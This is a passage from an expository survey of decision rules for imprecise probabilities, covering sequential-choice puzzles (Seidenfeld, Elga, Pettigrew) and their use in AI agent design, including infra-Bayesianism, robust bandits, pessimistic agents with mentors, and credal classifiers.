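Jaffray's *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* accepts a similar consequence. Jaffray traces the difficulty to combining two assumptions. The first, consequentialism, is that what the agent does at a given point does not depend on parts of the decision tree that are now out of reach. The second is that the agent works backwards, choosing what is best now given what they will choose later. Jaffray keeps consequentialism for the agent's preferences but gives it up for behaviour. The agent makes a plan and sticks to it, which the philosopher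 Edward McClennen called resolute choice. After heads, the agent would prefer to decline the ticket but buys it anyway. Jaffray describes the agent as a series of selves who share the goal of avoiding dominated strategies. This account is weakest for the self who sees heads, who must buy the ticket partly because of what would have happened on tails.

### Elga's pair of bets

The permissive rules have their own difficulty with sequences of choices. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) uses two bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. Bet A loses $10 if some claim R is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if R is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows that she will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and learns nothing in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

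Suppose the probability of R may be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −5 to 12.5, and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10. E-admissibility and maximality both permit the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, so the agent may end up with nothing.

The example has the same structure as the worry Levi took from Walley, which Levi answered by treating foreseen choices as one problem. This rules out a *plan* to refuse both bets, since taking both is $5 better in either case, but the agent can still end up refusing both. Taking only bet B is an E-admissible plan, because it is best if R has a probability of 0.6 or more. An agent with this plan refuses bet A. When bet B arrives, refusing it is also E-admissible, unless something binds the agent to the plan.

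Accounts differ on what Γ-maximin implies here. Pettigrew's *Choosing from a point of view* (2025) says that for some credal sets Γ-maximin requires refusing both bets of this kind, whereas the permissive rules only allow it. A summary of Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* says that Γ-maximin avoids the problem. The difference depends on whether the agent looks ahead. Each bet on its own has a negative lower expectation, so an agent who judges them separately refuses both. But an agent who already holds bet A will add bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. An agent who foresees this takes bet A. Γ-maximin with foresight therefore does better than the permissive rules in Elga's example, though foresight did not help it in Seidenfeld's.

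One defence of the permissive rules, which Pettigrew traces to Seidenfeld, is that permitting a bad sequence of choices is less objectionable than requiring it. This is true, but someone who thinks that refusing both bets is irrational will still want a rule that forbids it. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, argues that an acceptable rule of this kind exists, so Elga's argument is incomplete. Sud then repairs the argument with a more elaborate sequence of choices that is harder for defenders of imprecise probabilities to handle.

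Forgoing a sure gain is also different from accepting a sure loss. Schervish and colleagues call a gamble favourable if the agent *must* choose it when the only alternative is not to bet. They prove that under Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality, no finite collection of favourable gambles can add up to a loss in every state. Each favourable gamble has a positive expectation under every permissible distribution, so their sum does too, which would be impossible if the sum were negative in every state.

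The proof does not cover gambles that the agent is permitted but not required to accept. In version 2 of Levi's three-option example, G1 pays 45 or −55 and G2 pays −55 or 45. Accepting either gamble is E-admissible if the only alternative is to refuse it. An agent who is offered the two separately and accepts both loses 10 for certain. Γ-maximin prevents this because the agent chooses a gamble over not betting only if its lower expectation is at least zero.

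### Choosing a strategy in advance

Some philosophers deny that a bad series of choices shows that the agent was irrational at any one time. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, therefore proposes a test in which the agent faces only one decision problem. Before learning which one, the agent must choose a strategy that picks an option for each possible problem. A decision theory is self-undermining if it forbids the strategy of following its own advice. Pettigrew argues that no such theory can be correct, because it cannot be irrational to follow a correct theory of rationality.

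In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) apply the test to Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. They add £1 to every payoff of the bets that most people reject.

| Problem | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | Black, plus 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Red or yellow, plus 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
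| 2 | Black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Γ-maximin selects red in problem 1 and "black or yellow" in problem 2. Suppose that each problem has an even chance of coming up. Following Γ-maximin in each problem is then worth 5 whatever the colour of the ball, while making the opposite choices is worth 6. An agent who uses Γ-maximin to choose between these two strategies must therefore reject the one that follows Γ-maximin in each problem. Looking ahead does not help, because only one of the problems will arise.

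The example works because maxmin preferences violate the independence axiom, which is also why a maxmin agent can value a hedge. A strategy covering both problems is a hedge, and the agent loses that hedge once it learns which problem has come up. A defender of Γ-maximin could reply that the even odds are contrived. Pettigrew and colleagues take this objection seriously, but they also prove a more general result against Γ-maximin that covers many ways an agent might be uncertain about the problem it will face.

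Pettigrew's 2023 draft described nearly all the rules for sets of probabilities as self-undermining. The 2025 paper is less critical of E-admissibility and maximality. An agent can take one distribution from the credal set and maximise expected utility under it in every problem. If the agent treats the choice of problem as irrelevant to the state of the world, this strategy follows both rules, and both rules permit the agent to choose it.

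E-admissibility, however, forbids some strategies whose parts it allows. All four bets in the table are E-admissible in their own problems. But choosing red over black requires the probability of black to be at most 7/30, and choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires it to be at least 13/30. No single distribution meets both conditions, so the combined strategy is not E-admissible if each problem has some chance of arising. Maximality also forbids this strategy when the two problems are equally likely, because the opposite strategy is always worth 1 more, but it would forbid no strategy if problem 1 had only a 10% chance of arising.

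An agent who applies E-admissibility to strategies must therefore choose as if one distribution in the set were the right one. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that this is close to what Levi called *imprecise* belief, although Levi intended E-admissibility for *indeterminate* belief. The two kinds of agent still differ when they face a single choice, because the indeterminate agent can find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

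## Worst-case choice in the design of AI agents, 2020 to 2026

Philosophers debate which choices are rational for an agent with a given credal set, while some AI safety researchers study the same rules because they want to prove in advance that a learning agent will do reasonably well. The standard proofs assume that the agent's list of possible environments includes the true one. Γ-maximin gives a guarantee under a weaker assumption. If the true distribution lies anywhere in the credal set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation of the option it chose.

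Engineers were already using the worst-case rule in 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui applied it to robust Markov decision processes. In these processes, the environment moves between states, and the agent knows only a set of possible probabilities for each move.

### When the true environment is not on the list

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the problem using a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, this learner gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the learner settles on 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. But suppose the results come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner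 gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and each mistake lasts longer than the one before. More data never helps, because no fixed bias describes the sequence.

Gelb argues that an AI agent in the real world is always in this position. The world contains the agent, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent and of any other agents modelling it.

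Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy proposed a response called infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Each of the agent's hypotheses describes only part of the environment. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is the set of all distributions over sequences with this property, and it leaves the remaining bits open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the robot can only assign a set of distributions to what people will do. The true distribution still has to lie in one of the agent's sets, which is a much easier condition to meet than describing the environment exactly, though a vaguer hypothesis gives a weaker guarantee.

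### Betting against a predictor

Gelb also gives an example in which the environment responds to the agent. Two yes-or-no questions have four equally likely combinations of answers. A powerful predictor called Omega asks one of the questions, and the agent can bet yes, bet no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks the answer has an even chance of being yes expects to gain 5 cents by betting. But the bets the agent intends to make on the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can pick a question that the agent will get wrong. If Omega always does so, the agent loses an average of 47.5 cents per round over all rounds.

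An infra-Bayesian agent can use a credal set that allows any connection between the answers and Omega's choice of question. The lower expectation of every way of betting is then −$0.475, so the agent refuses to bet. A Bayesian could also refuse, but would need a model in which the result depends on what the agent bets.

E-admissibility rules out refusing to bet. Under any single distribution, the chances of winning by always betting yes and by always betting no add up to 1, so at least one of these bets wins with probability at least 1/2. That bet is worth at least 5 cents, which is better than refusing. Version 1 of Levi's three-option example has the same structure, and E-admissibility eliminated the safe option R there. Levi's reasoning was persuasive in that case because the probability stayed the same whichever gamble the agent took. Here, Omega picks the question after predicting the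 bet, so the relevant distribution changes with the agent's choice.

If Omega could not predict a coin toss, using one to decide between yes and no would be worth 5 cents whatever Omega did. Diffractor and Vanessa avoid relying on this by treating a random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or another agent may be able to read it. On this approach, the answer to the old dispute over whether mixtures are always available depends on the agent's hardware.

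### Updating without abandoning the plan

A maximin agent that updates its credal set in the ordinary way may abandon a good plan, as in Seidenfeld's ticket problem. Infra-Bayesianism changes the update to prevent this. It replaces each distribution μ in the set with an *a-measure*, which also has a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give its value for a payoff function f as

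a(f) = λE_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation of f is the lowest value of a(f) over the whole set, and the agent chooses the policy for which this is highest. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is ordinary Γ-maximin. After an observation, the agent updates in three steps:

1. It removes the probability that each μ gave to histories the observation has ruled out, without scaling the rest back up to 1. The set therefore keeps a record of how strongly each distribution predicted the observation.
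2. It adds to each offset the expected payoff that its plan would have earned in the ruled-out histories, weighted by their probability.
3. It shifts and rescales all the a-measures together, so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. This leaves the order of the options unchanged.

If the set contains only one a-measure, the offset adds the same amount to every option and the result is Bayesian updating. With several a-measures, the offsets can differ, and this can change which option has the best worst case.

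In Seidenfeld's problem, the agent plans to buy the 0.35 ticket whichever way the coin lands, instead of taking a sure 0.05. The agent then sees heads. The scale becomes 0.5, and the offset is half of what buying on tails would have been worth.

| Probability of E | Offset from tails | Value of buying | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 + 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225 |
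| 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.025 − 0.05 = −0.025 |
| Lowest value | | 0.15 | −0.025 |

The agent buys, as planned. With ordinary conditioning, it would have declined. Before the toss, buying on heads and buying on tails hedged each other, and the offset keeps the other half of that hedge in the calculation. (One offset is negative only because the payoffs are not on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.35 to each payoff fixes this without changing the comparison between buying and declining.)

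The update preserves the agent's plan, whether or not it was a good one. Suppose the agent had intended to decline on tails. The offset would then be 0.025 under every distribution. After heads, buying would have a lowest value of −0.025 and declining would be worth 0.05, so the agent would decline again. It therefore has to find the best complete plan before the toss.

Jaffray's resolute agent buys the ticket after heads despite preferring to decline it. An infra-Bayesian agent prefers to buy, because the offset in its valuation still includes the tails branch. This makes the agent consistent over time, but anyone who thinks payoffs that can no longer occur are irrelevant will object to the offset.

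### Learning which guarantee is available

An agent that started with a very wide set and never narrowed it would be safe but not very useful. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) began a theory of how an agent that starts with such a set can learn. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose rewards are uncertain. In the robust version, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and the agent does not know which hypothesis is true. In each round the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's true set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.

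The agent's regret over T rounds is T times V minus its expected total reward, where V is the highest lower expectation of any arm under the true hypothesis. This compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. Comparing it with the best action in hindsight would be more demanding, and Appel and Kosoy cite a result that regret by that standard can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They also point out that a vague hypothesis and a more specific one can both be true. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn at least about as much as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis, so it can take advantage of a benign environment if one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment benign.

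*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a practical, polynomial-time algorithm for a case with linear rewards and constraints. Its regret, or total shortfall, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

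A simpler version of their learner combines pessimism with optimism. It keeps a set of average outcomes it treats as possible for each arm, and picks the arm with the best worst case in that set. The set starts small and grows only when observations don't fit it, so the learner tends to overrate arms it has not tried, which encourages exploration.

### Experiments with two arms

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems. Their first test of worst-case choice was a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets both probabilities afresh at each step. The agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. It does so even if arm 1 keeps giving more reward, because past rewards are no evidence about the next step.

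Always pulling arm 2 falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per step, while always pulling arm 1 can fall short by 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain that the true values lay at a particular corner of the permitted range, so some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have favoured arm 2. The test is therefore better evidence that an arbitrary prior is dangerous than that worst-case choice beats Bayesian agents in general.

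E-admissibility permits both arms, because arm 1 is best if the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and arm 2 is best if they are 0.3 and 0.8. Both arms are therefore also maximal, so neither rule would stop an agent from pulling arm 1 forever.

The second test, the trap bandit, leaves more room for learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but it considers the worst case for whether the world is risky instead of assigning a probability. The greedy Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky and always choose the option with the highest expected reward. Regret here is how far an agent's expected reward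 falls below that of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

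The figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, against 0.3 for the other, so each pull of it adds 9.6 to the agent's regret. In the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the trapped arm once, and the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulls it more than 60 times. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, hardly helps, as its median regret with the wrong prior is 595.2.

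The infra-Bayesian agent does badly in safe worlds because it learns from its pulls which arm gives the higher reward, then avoids that arm because it would have the trap in a risky world. The better arm gives 0.4 more reward per pull, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Once the agent stops pulling the better arm, it cannot find out that the arm was safe.

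The Bayesian agent's prior also had to be very wrong for it to fail so badly. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% per pull, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward will avoid that arm whenever it assigns a probability above 4% to the world being risky. A fairly cautious prior would therefore have given the same protection, though someone would have had to choose it.

Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent chooses well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. But the agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tests how it handles predictors, not worst-case choice. All the experiments use small sets of hypotheses and stateless problems, in which one choice does not affect the situation the agent faces next. They therefore do not test whether the offset keeps a plan with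 several steps intact, which is its main purpose.

### How large should the set be?

The trap bandit agent was cautious because its designers always kept the risky world in its set. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead uses a Bayesian posterior to select the models. The paper's idealised agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and adds them to the set in that order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case over those models.

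Suppose four models have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar policy is worth 0.5 under all of them, and a novel policy is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 respectively. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models, so the novel policy has a worst case of 0.8 and the agent adopts it. With β = 0.95, the agent also considers the third model, so the novel policy's worst case falls to 0.1 and the agent keeps to the familiar policy.

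Such an agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor decide if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent is very unlikely ever to cause an event of a given kind that has never happened before. This is useful for safety because the designers do not need to describe the event, but the result applies to welcome events as well as disasters.

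These proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism was developed to weaken. Cohen and Hutter reply that the class of models can include every computable one, although nobody could run the resulting agent. Their agent also applies the worst-case rule again after each observation, with no offset. If its set contained models that gave E probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, it would abandon the plan in Seidenfeld's problem.

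Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a cautious estimate to block actions, not to choose them. They start from a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is true. Taking the highest probability of harm that any member predicts would certainly be safe, but one implausible theory could then veto everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore select the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. For example:

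| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the system uses 0.5 as its bound on the risk and rejects the action if 0.5 is above an agreed threshold. Averaging over the theories would give 0.064, and taking the pure worst case would give 1.

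The bound holds once the true theory has the highest posterior probability. The selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, but its probability is no higher, so it must predict at least as much harm. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the true theory has a prior above zero, the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior probability. The result sets no limit on how long this takes, and until then the bound may be too low. In the example, it would be too low if C were true. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that are not independent, but these hold only with some probability. In either case, someone still has to supply data about what counts as harm.

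A set of probabilities can also come directly from data. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) propose inferring it from several training datasets, so that it reflects how much the underlying distribution varies between them.

### Systems that return several answers

Γ-maximin almost always selects a single option, however large the set of probabilities. Some classifiers use E-admissibility or maximality instead, so that the number of answers reflects how much information is missing. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2022) studies systems that decide which of several labels apply to an item. One example has two labels and four candidate distributions, and 01 means that only the second label applies. The system treats all errors as equally bad.

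| Distribution | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

E-admissibility returns 00, 10 and 11, each of which is the most probable answer under some distribution. Maximality also returns 01, because no single alternative is more probable under all four. Γ-maximin would return only 11, whose lowest probability is 0.2. (The difference between the first two rules depends on using just these four distributions. The even average of the first and last gives every answer a probability of 0.25, so 01 becomes E-admissible if the set is convex.)

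Both permissive rules guarantee that the answers include the best one for the true distribution, if that distribution is in the set, but a larger set produces more answers. When the system counts errors label by label, a simple method is to apply a label if its probability is above 1/2 throughout the set, leave it off if the probability is below 1/2 throughout, and otherwise abstain. This method applies a label whose probability ranges from 0.55 to 0.8, but abstains if the range widens to 0.45 to 0.8. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke show that it can abstain more than the two rules require, but matches them exactly when the system models each label separately. In their experiments, the classifiers tended to be cautious on difficult items that a classifier with one distribution got wrong.

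Such methods can require a lot of computation when there are many possible answers. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen (2022), in *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*, apply the same rules to rankings of labels. Ten labels have more than 3.6 million rankings, so they look for ways to avoid comparing every pair.

A classifier can pass an unresolved case to a person, but an agent in the middle of a task may not have time to ask. If a self-driving car finds both braking and swerving admissible, it needs a further rule to choose between them, because doing nothing is itself one of the options. Levi's security test would serve, and in the first bandit experiment it would select arm 2, as Γ-maximin does. Where there is time to ask, the designer has to decide which disagreements are worth a person's attention. Cohen and Hutter's agent usually asks when the mentor seems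 likely to do better than the agent's own worst case. It does not ask merely because its models disagree.
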